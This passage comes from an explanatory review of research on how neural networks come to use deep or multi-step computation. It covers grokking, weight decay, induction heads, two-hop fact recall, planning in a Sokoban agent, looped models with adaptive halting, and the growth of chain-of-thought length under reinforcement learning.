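e^(7.5ρ)

where ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which the network would normally grok. Holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time. A large norm therefore delays grokking without preventing it. This is compatible with the efficiency account, because a network with a fixed norm can still raise its scores by shifting weight to the more efficient circuit.

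The effect may not carry over to ordinary language models. It changed when Truong and colleagues added layer normalisation, which lets the size of the weights vary without changing what the network computes. On a parity task, keeping the weights large didn't produce the same delay.

Depth has no clear effect on the timing. Manir and Rupa also compared the wider four-layer networks described earlier, all of which grokked, with one-layer transformers. The delay averaged 45,600 steps for the four-layer networks and 50,800 for the transformers, a ratio of 1.11. An earlier estimate had put the ratio at 2.18, before the researchers corrected the training settings. Even the corrected comparison used a different optimiser and weight decay strength for each design.

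The choice of nonlinear function mattered more, and its effect depended on the other settings. These four-layer networks used GELU and grokked 4.3 times as fast as versions with ReLU. In the earlier set-up, every four-layer GELU network failed, while two of the five ReLU versions grokked. A difference in grokking time between a shallow network and a deep one is therefore poor evidence of a bias for or against depth.

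### Grokking while the weights grow

The efficiency account depends on weight decay, which penalises large weights, but some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They speculate that gradient descent has an implicit bias with a similar effect, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but usually slower.

The networks in *When Data Falls Short*, mentioned earlier, are weaker evidence against the account than they first appear. They learned partly from the outputs of a network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus, and those outputs may have guided them towards the general method. Without this teacher, networks trained without weight decay failed to grok within 15,000 steps.

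Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give a cleaner counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent with no weight decay and no teacher. The network grokked while its norm increased.

They propose that the network first trains in a "lazy" phase, in which its features hardly change from their random starting values. It fits the examples by combining those features, much as in the kernel theory used earlier to study shortcuts. If the features suit the task badly, this solution fails on new examples. Later the network enters a "rich" phase, in which it learns better features and generalises.

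One example is a quadratic function of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, while a network that learns its features needs only about D. With an amount of data between the two, the network can generalise only after its features change, so slow feature learning delays generalisation.

Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny adjustments to the weights can fit the data, so the features barely change. Increasing the constant lengthened the delay, and reducing it made grokking disappear, even in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The initial parameter norm was the same throughout. This account explains how a network can grok while its norm rises, and why large initial weights cause long delays, since they also make training lazy. It doesn't obviously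 explain ungrokking, where a network loses good features it already has.

The two accounts could both be right. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, then a slow drift through solutions that fit the data towards those with a smaller norm. In this picture, leaving the lazy phase and reducing the norm are parts of the same process.

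*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) finds that rounding error is part of the reason networks so often get stuck without weight decay. To turn scores into probabilities, a program adds up e^score for all the candidate answers. Standard 32-bit numbers have limited precision, so once the right answer leads by about 17 points, adding the term for another candidate doesn't change the total. The calculated error is then exactly zero, the right answer's score produces no more gradient, and learning can stop before the network generalises.

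Scores get this large because scaling them all up reduces the error without changing any answer. In many networks, enlarging the weights scales up the scores. Prieto and colleagues found that soon after a network had fitted its training data, its updates pointed largely in the direction that enlarges the weights. When they replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay, while their norm rose substantially. When they instead removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, the delay in generalising disappeared, and a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps.

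Weight decay pulls the weights back along this same direction, which would explain why it produces grokking so reliably. The explanation also fits Kumar and colleagues' counterexample, a network trained with a squared-error loss. That loss penalises scores that overshoot, so training wouldn't keep scaling them up. However, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise in such settings. Their account explains why learning stalls, but not why the network arrives at a general solution once learning resumes. It also doesn't predict ungrokking, which happens with weight decay switched on.

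The efficiency account has the best support for networks trained with weight decay, since it predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it. It can't fully explain what happens without weight decay. Truong and colleagues cite experiments in which penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions led to grokking, and others in which extra depth did so without any explicit penalty.

Weight decay may also matter less once a network has generalised. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that a transformer that had grokked a bracket-matching task kept its general algorithm after researchers removed weight decay. But the efficiency account doesn't cover the late collapse described in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, which happened without weight decay and on the original training data, after about ten million steps.

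### Six neurons replace a thousand

The winning solution sometimes uses far fewer components than the memorised one. Merrill and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on a parity task, in which three of 40 inputs determined the answer. They then removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, in five runs, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce them. These neurons' weights had grown rapidly around the time of grokking, while the weights of the others slowly shrank.

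Weight decay was shrinking the unused neurons, which may explain the apparent preference for less computation. Four neurons can compute the same parity, but none of the runs found that solution. The Fourier circuit used most of its network's neurons, so grokking doesn't consistently lead to solutions that use few. The parity network, too, had a single layer of neurons, so serial depth couldn't affect which solution won.

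### Two lookups replace one

In a deeper network, the general solution can take more steps than the memorised one. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts about 2,000 entities, in the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964". The training data also contained many combined facts, such as "Barack's wife is born in 1964", and the networks were tested on completing combinations they hadn't seen.

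The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of the unseen combinations right. It took about 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of them right.

Wang and colleagues used patching and the logit lens to find what had changed. In the finished network, the lower layers look up the first fact and hold the linking entity (Michelle, in the example) at layer 5. The upper layers then use it to look up the second fact. The linking entity was already readable at layer 5 before the network grokked, but altering it had little effect on the answer. They conclude that before grokking the network had mostly recalled each combined fact directly, and that the extra training built the second lookup. They analysed training examples, so the network had changed its method for questions it already answered correctly.

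Their explanation is again efficiency, measured roughly by the number of facts each solution has to store. The training data had 7.2 combined facts for each of the roughly 38,000 single facts available for combining. Direct recall has to store both kinds, about 312,000 facts in total. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of the single facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or about 76,000.

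The results fit this calculation. With 18 combined facts for each single fact, direct recall has to store even more, and the delay almost vanished: the network got 96.7% of unseen combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no such difference. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay. In this task, the delay seems to depend on how much less the general method has to store, not on the absolute number of examples.

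This experiment bears more directly on depth than any other on grokking. Both methods fitted the training data, the same network could carry out either, and training continued long enough for the slower one to develop. The network ended up using two lookups in a row, where direct recall needs one. A strong bias towards few serial steps should have kept it at direct recall. The bias could still exist but be weaker than the pressure to store less, and the network did learn direct recall first.

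Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many layers direct recall used, so the comparison is incomplete. Recognising a combination of one entity and two relations could take several layers. They also counted stored facts rather than measuring each circuit's parameter norm.

The two-step circuit couldn't combine facts that had appeared in training only by themselves, even after two million training steps. This was because training didn't reward storing a second copy of those facts in the upper layers, where the second lookup happens. When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share weights with the last four, the network did learn to combine such facts, though slowly.

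A different task produced a circuit without this weakness. A network trained to identify the older of two entities learned to look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers. It needed only one copy of each fact, and it could compare entities whose ages it had seen only as standalone facts. Looking up the ages in parallel saves a serial step, but it also avoids storing every fact twice, so we can't tell from this result which saving led training to this circuit.

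## Why do circuits that span several layers form?

Language models also learn a two-step circuit from ordinary text early in training. It centres on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Researchers know the circuit's two steps and roughly when it forms, so they can use it to study why training makes one layer depend on another's output.

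### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read A B C A B and has to predict the next token. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position so far, and copies information from the positions whose keys match best. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how two such heads in different layers solve the problem:

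1. A head in an earlier layer copies each token to the position after it. Every position then holds its own token and a mark showing the token before.
2. The current token is B, so a head in a later layer searches for a position with the mark B.
3. The later head copies the token it finds there, C, and raises C's score as the next token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
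| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Mark | none | A | B | C | A |

The rule works for any A, B and C, even in repeated sequences of random tokens, so it isn't a table of memorised word pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also saw signs in GPT-2 of a different version that also takes two steps. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous B and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position after it.

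A single layer of attention can't easily do the same. Position 3 holds only a C until some layer marks it as following a B, so a query for B can't match it. The query can match the earlier B at position 2, but position 2 doesn't contain the C.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem. To solve the task on inputs of n tokens, a one-layer transformer needs

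h · m · p ≥ c · n

where h is the number of attention heads, m is the width, p is the number of bits of precision and c is a constant. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and about log n bits. Doubling the input therefore doubles the size that one layer needs, but adds only a constant number of bits to the precision that two layers need.

The proof imagines that Alice has a list of k bits and Bob wants one of them. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so she has to send at least k bits. They then build a sequence in which Bob puts a symbol before each of Alice's bits: a question mark before the one he wants and a 0 before the others. The sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

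0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

A model that solves the induction task will output 0, the bit that followed the earlier question mark. In a single layer, each head only takes a weighted average over the positions, so Alice can summarise her share of all the averages in a message of about h·m·p bits. If this were far below k, Bob could use the transformer to get any of the k bits from a message too short to contain them. The argument fails for two layers because, after the first, the contents of Alice's positions depend on Bob's symbols.

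The solution with fewer serial steps therefore needs a much larger network as inputs grow. On this task, a preference for few steps conflicts with a preference for small solutions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites a similar lower bound for checking nested brackets.

### A sudden change early in training

Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers without MLP layers. With no attention layers, a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds what they call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token changes which token the model predicts after the current one. For instance, "bank" earlier in the text might make "account" more likely after "savings". Induction heads appeared only in models with two attention layers.

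Elhage and colleagues found that most second-layer heads in the two-layer model they analysed hardly used the first layer and acted as extra skip-trigram heads. They later corrected an error in the diagram behind this observation. They speculate that a couple of induction heads were more useful in the second layer than the skip-trigram heads they displaced, but that no other combination of heads was.

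Induction heads rule out a strict preference for shallow solutions, since the network could have used every second-layer head independently of the first layer. They don't rule out a mild preference, because a network without them predicts repeated text less well, so the shallower solution wasn't equally good. Most of the heads did remain independent, as we would expect from a mild preference, but that may be because skip-trigrams were more useful.

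Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to the weights. Their measure was how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, at the later position.

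Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss fell unusually steeply, making a visible bump in the training curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes. The theorem alone may not explain why, because it leaves the constant c unspecified. Olsson and colleagues' small models had 12 heads and a width of 768, so with 16-bit numbers h·m·p is about 147,000, well above their maximum input of 8,192 tokens. A one-layer solution might therefore have existed that training didn't find.

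The new circuit made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During the window, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", as we'd expect if they had begun to copy whatever followed a word the last time it appeared.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, a job that normally takes a head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. The task therefore needs a second layer only because of how standard attention works. They also removed individual heads from trained models and found that, in small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from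 induction heads.

They graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, they had only about 15 snapshots of training and no experiments that removed heads. They also point out that models may learn to combine layers in many ways at this point in training, with induction heads as just one result. Yin and Steinhardt later credited a different set of heads with learning tasks from a few examples. These doubts concern how much induction heads contribute and don't affect the finding that heads with this behaviour formed in every model with more than one layer.

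### Simple statistics first

Networks usually learn cruder statistics before they form induction heads. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before, with new probabilities for every sequence. Take the sequence A B A C A B A, where the symbols are A, B and C. According to Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the networks' predictions went through three stages, which would look like this:

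| Stage | What the network uses | Probability of A, B, C next |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Middle | How often each symbol has appeared | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 |
| Late | What has followed A so far | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

Only the last stage needs induction heads. On another task, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that early in training, first-layer heads directly improved the predictions. By the end of training, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because the first layer now influenced the output through the second layer.

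*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) gives the clearest explanation of the delay. A network with two attention layers and a classifier was given eight items, each followed by its label, and had to label a ninth item that matched one of them. There were 32 possible labels. At first the network learned only to pick a random label from the sequence, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. After a slow phase, both parts of the induction circuit appeared together and accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

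Reddy reduces this to a model with three adjustable quantities. One is how strongly the first layer marks each label with the item before it, another is how strongly the second layer searches for matching marks, and the third is how well the classifier recognises the label it receives. Marks are useless until the second layer searches for them, and the search is useless until the classifier can read what it finds. If all three quantities start at zero, only the classifier receives any training signal, and its strength is

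(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

where L is the number of possible labels and N is the number in the sequence. With 32 and 8, this is about 0.04. Once the classifier has improved enough, the signal for the two attention layers grows quickly and they form together.

If every label appears in every sequence, L equals N and the signal is zero. Picking a random label from the sequence then doesn't help, so the network has no easy first step. When Reddy trained networks with eight possible labels, all present each time, only two of six runs learned the circuit in the usual way. The other four got stuck at a worse solution. Learning a crude strategy first can therefore help a deeper circuit form. The delay arises because training has to adjust several parts before any of them helps, as with the carry in arithmetic. It doesn't depend on how long the circuit takes to run. Reddy notes that the slow phase may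 be unnecessary in large language models, which use some training techniques this network lacked.

Aoyama and colleagues looked for what sets the delay in language models. The number of training updates before induction heads emerged was about

574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of text sequences in a batch and C is the length of each in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The formula fitted models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights, and the size of the model made no significant difference. Having spare layers apparently neither hurried the circuit nor held it back.

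Longer sequences seem to both slow and speed up the formation of induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges in a minimal version of the task grows with the square of the input length. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make the right token harder to find, but that in natural text they also contain more repetition and give the model more tokens per update.

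No special batch of data triggers the formation of induction heads, although they appear to form suddenly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples with the most influence on these heads were spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples during the period when the heads normally emerge.

How much the circuit would help matters more. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it again. When reappearances made up a tenth of all tokens, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, induction heads didn't form, however often tokens reappeared.

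We'd expect a threshold like this if training used extra depth only when it reduced the loss enough to outweigh some penalty, but the threshold doesn't show that the penalty is on depth. A weak pattern also gives gradient descent a weak signal, so the circuit might have formed with more training. As with shortcut features, difficulty in learning could explain the result without any preference for fewer steps.

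### Replacing a strategy after learning it

Networks can also lose an in-context strategy after learning it, as Singh and others reported in 2023. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated why in a 2025 follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP layers on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence showed two labelled images and then a third, from the same class as one of the two, for the network to label. Every class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the matching image's label or memorise the label for each character.

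Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels to tell these strategies apart. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and Y had 25, but a test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. A network that copies will label another X as 25, while one that relies on memory will answer 24. Early in training the networks copied. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences they showed both strategies, and after that they relied on memory.

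In its final, hybrid strategy, the network had memorized which label went with each character but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence. When the sequence contained the correct label but not the matching image, the network chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time.

A one-layer network can learn this hybrid, while copying normally takes two layers. The finished network still used both layers, so training had not arrived at the one-layer solution. The second layer uses keys to select what to read, and copies information called values. Accuracy fell to 57.5% when Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's effect on the keys, and to 59.3% when they removed its effect on the values, where guessing gives 50%. During the switch, the second layer hardly changed, but first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own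 position instead.

Normally the matching image was a different drawing of the same character, so copying required the network to match two varying images, while memory matched an image to a fixed label. When the researchers used the identical image instead, the copying strategy lasted. Copying still needed two layers and memory could still work with one, so a strong preference for fewer layers should again have made the network switch from copying to memory. The strategies' accuracy on the task explains the difference better. The same change also helped copying in 12-layer transformers, although copying had been fading so slowly there that the researchers didn't see it disappear.

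The networks learned copying first, even though it is the strategy that needs two layers, so networks don't always learn shallow methods before deeper ones. But when Singh and colleagues gave every sequence new labels, so that only copying could work, the networks made almost no progress for a long time. They learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished normal training. In normal training, learning the slower strategy apparently also produced a part that copying could use.

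Reddy's smaller networks didn't lose in-context learning, and Reddy suggests that larger ones may slowly memorise a finite training set. In the two-hop experiment described earlier, the change went the other way, from direct recall to two lookups in a row. A general preference for fewer steps doesn't predict both results.

### Planning ahead in Sokoban

Some networks learn to use many more serial steps than an induction head takes. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analysed a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being programmed to plan. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, which gives nine layers of sequential computation. It also keeps its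 internal state between moves, so a plan can develop across several moves.

The internal state contains a set of grids, called channels, the same shape as the board. Many of the channels stand for a direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the network will push it right. The network builds a plan in stages:

1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
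2. It extends these path segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that an alternative can develop.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing what selected channels had stored from earlier moves, leaving the network to recompute them from the current image. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. When the researchers changed the values in the box and agent channels to make the network take a different move that they had chosen, it did so in 88.1% of cases. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks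 trained from different starting weights.

The plan is deep, but the network reduces the number of serial steps by extending paths from both ends at once. If each step extends a path by one square at each growing end, a path of 12 squares takes six steps instead of 12. The network also extends paths all over the board in parallel, including many it will never use.

Extra serial steps also need no extra weights in this architecture, because every pass through the layers uses the same ones. We therefore can't infer from the Sokoban results how readily training would produce the same planning method in a standard transformer, which would have to store the method again in later layers, as with the facts in the two-hop task.

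The network even gives up some reward for more computation. It loses 0.1 points with every move, yet earlier work found that it often pauses for a few moves before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. In another experiment, the success rate of a network of the same design rose by 4.7% when it was shown the first image ten times before moving. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a strict preference for fast solutions. But the longer computation solves more puzzles, so the results don't show what training would do if a quicker method worked equally well.

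Researchers have also looked for planning inside networks that play games other than Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jenner and others that reports evidence of learned look-ahead in a network that plays chess.

The Sokoban network favours short paths, but this is different from training favouring fast algorithms. The values in its channels don't record a path's length. A shorter path usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, and it then suppresses the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues made the network take the longer of two paths by interfering with this process.

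## What happens when a model can choose how long to compute?

Solutions can differ in running time only when the model chooses how many steps to take, either by looping over the same layers until it stops or by writing a chain of thought. Researchers can then penalise steps, remove the penalty, and see whether training still shortens the computation.

### A price on every step

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let recurrent networks take several steps on each input. After every step, an extra unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If the unit produces 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after the third step. Its output is then a weighted average of the three steps' outputs, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and the remaining 0.2. Training minimises

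prediction error + τ · (N + R)

where N is the number of steps, R is the last weight and τ is the price. In the example, the charge is 3.2τ. R is there because N jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives gradient descent nothing to adjust.

According to Graves, a network with no limit on its computation tends to compute for as long as it can, because this delays a prediction that might be wrong. The experiments don't test this directly, since the lowest penalty per step was 0.0001, but they show how the networks responded to different penalties. On a parity task with up to 64 bits, networks restricted to one step got almost 40% of the answers wrong. With penalties of 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%. The lowest penalties produced the most accurate networks, but the number of steps varied widely between networks that solved the task, so training with a low penalty didn't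 reliably find a fast solution.

The same thing happened on chains of logic operations. When the penalty on computing time was low, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single operation. With a high penalty, the networks took only one step and did no better than ordinary ones. On addition, the networks found a correct solution at every penalty, but only those with the highest penalties came close to the school method's one step per digit.

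The form of the penalty also matters. When Graves penalised the expected number of steps instead, the networks learned to put nearly all the stopping probability on the first step but keep computing. They made the last step's output so large that it dominated the average.

A network predicting the characters of Wikipedia articles took extra steps at spaces and punctuation, but not on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict but can't be predicted any better with more computation.

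### Gates that drift to the last loop

Looped language models apply this idea to transformers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained the Ouro models, which have 1.4 or 2.6 billion weights. These models send each token through the same layers up to four times. After each loop, a small gate gives the probability of stopping there. The training loss averages the prediction errors after each loop, weighted by these probabilities.

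With only this loss, the gate eventually puts all its probability on the last loop. Later loops usually predict a little better, so gradient descent shifts weight towards them. They then receive more of the training signal, improve further and gain still more weight. A strong bias towards fast solutions should have prevented this. But the feedback comes from how the loss is weighted, so it doesn't show a general preference for slow solutions either.

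Zhu and colleagues counteract the drift with a term that rewards spreading the probability over all four loops. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only if another loop lowers the loss by more than about 0.005, which in effect penalises each extra loop.

The drift also occurs when extra loops are nearly useless. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models with up to eight loops. At the smallest size, a model trained to run three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte of text worse than one trained to run eight, compared with a gap of 0.24 between the smallest and largest models. They added a penalty that pulled the gate towards an average of about three loops. When the penalty was weak, the expected number of loops climbed well past three during training, and tokens ran more than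 six loops even under a very lenient stopping rule. With a penalty ten times as strong, tokens stopped after about three.

Too strong a penalty on computation steps can make a model stop too early. *RecurTrace* (2026) added two kinds of step penalty to a looped model whose other weights were frozen. Both made the model stop after one loop at every strength tried.

The loss also affects how early the answer becomes available. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small models with up to six loops on arithmetic modulo 23. They scored the answer after every loop, and stopped each trained model once it was confident enough. When every loop counted equally in the loss, the models needed an average of 2.7 loops to reach 98% accuracy. When earlier loops counted more, they needed 1.5. The models could solve the task in fewer loops, but learned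 to do so only when the loss gave more weight to early answers.

### Do harder inputs get more loops?

In controlled tasks, models that can choose how long to compute take more steps on harder problems. Popescu and colleagues found that predictions for longer expressions stayed uncertain for more loops, and that learned gates stopped later on them. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a looped model that stops when its internal state settles, which also takes more iterations on harder problems.

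The evidence is less clear for language models. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that the Ouro models stop after two or three loops on nearly all tokens, depending mainly on the threshold the user sets. Most tokens stop at the same loop as the token before. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the term that spreads out the probabilities, which applies to every token separately and so makes the gate treat easy and hard tokens alike. They propose applying the term to the average over a batch instead.

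The few tokens that get extra loops seem to matter, though. In the 2.6-billion-weight reasoning model, going from exactly two loops per token to an average of 2.3 raised the average score on six benchmarks from 48.9% to 58.5%. Wu and colleagues tested the choice of tokens more directly by shuffling the loop counts among the tokens. This removed about two-fifths of their best small model's advantage over a model that ran the same number of loops on every token.

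The number of loops a model needs before its predictions settle doesn't always match how difficult people find a question. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) took about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. It stopped when two successive predictions were nearly the same, without using a learned gate.

### Why reasoning gets longer in training

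Chains of thought provide evidence from much larger models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, whose score depended only on getting the right answer and using the right format, not on how much it wrote.

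The average response grew steadily longer during training, while accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. After 8,200 training steps, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. The simplest explanation is that longer reasoning earned more reward. Writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it can't solve in one forward pass, even if each pass uses no more of its layers than before.

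The training method may also have contributed. R1-Zero used GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO then divides each answer's update by its length. If a wrong answer has a relative score of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Each token of a right answer likewise gets a larger reward when the answer is short, so training favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

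Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with another that gave some questions too much weight, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original method and with the corrected one. Under the corrected method, responses still got longer as the reward rose, but they stopped growing once the improvement slowed. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were also much shorter than under the original method. So in this model, some of the growth came with higher reward and some from the bias. They didn't retrain R1-Zero, so we don't know the proportions for that model.

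The size of the bias is disputed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training with a related method on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, but larger in a later method called GSPO. It also notes that the bias pushes a model towards shorter responses if it is usually right and longer ones if it is usually wrong.

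### What a deeper proof costs to learn

A model might avoid long procedures because they take long to learn, even if running them costs nothing extra in the loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured this cost of learning. They generated logic problems with four candidate conclusions, only one of which followed from the given facts, and controlled the depth of the proof. They then trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning, letting it reason in writing, and counted the training steps T it needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems with proofs of up to D levels. The results fit

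T = a · D^γ

where a and γ are constants for each kind of logic. They made the logic more expressive by adding one kind of rule at a time:

| Rules allowed | γ | Increase in training steps when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| If–then | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

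With only if–then rules, each extra level takes about the same amount of training. With richer rules, each level takes more training than the last, but the growth fits a power law in depth better than an exponential.

Training steps don't measure how long the model takes to answer. Deeper problems also have longer prompts and responses, so each training step involves more computation. When Wang and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead of steps, the exponent for the richest logic rose from 2.60 to 3.12.

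The order of the training problems also had a large effect on how hard a deep procedure was to learn. On problems with "and", γ was 2.36 when the model trained only on proofs of the full depth, 1.70 when it trained on a mixture of depths, and 1.33 when the depth increased gradually. The target problems and their proofs were the same each time, so the procedure took the same number of logical steps to carry out.

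A model whose training stops early may handle only shallow proofs, because deeper ones take longer to learn. But like Davidovich and Ringel's experiments, the study compares different problems, not two solutions to the same problem.

### Brevity without a price

A built-in preference for brevity should be easiest to see on questions that a model already answers correctly every time. GRPO gives no training signal on these questions, because every answer scores the same as the group average. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses to these questions still kept getting longer, so any preference for brevity was too weak to prevent it. Words that introduce further reasoning became more common on both hard and easy questions, which suggests that a habit learned on hard questions spread to easy ones.

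This helps explain why reasoning models often write far more than they need to. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on trivial problems they sometimes produce outputs tens or even hundreds of times longer than ordinary models do, for little gain. Accuracy often rises with length up to a point and then falls. Rewarding accuracy alone could therefore discourage some very long reasoning, even without a separate preference for short answers.

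Responses can also get shorter without an explicit length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank a model's responses to almost nothing. The paper explains that terse answers were enough to earn the reward. GRPO's division by length could also have contributed, since it favours short correct answers. The paper's own method also scores the reasoning, and on the same task it produced responses that grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty.

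Most training runs also indirectly penalise long responses, because developers limit response length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a response cut off at the limit scores zero even if its reasoning was sound. In two of the projects it reviews, average lengths settled well below the limit, at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000 and about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000. The averages may have settled there because more reasoning no longer improved the models' scores, or because some of the longest responses were hitting the limit.

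Explicit length penalties shorten reasoning, sometimes without reducing accuracy. The length-aware reward in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) made responses shorter and, in many settings, more accurate. But *Know When to Stop* (2026) argues that penalising every token also penalises reasoning that a hard problem needs. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) instead compares a model's longer and shorter answers to each question and rewards whichever length is currently more accurate.

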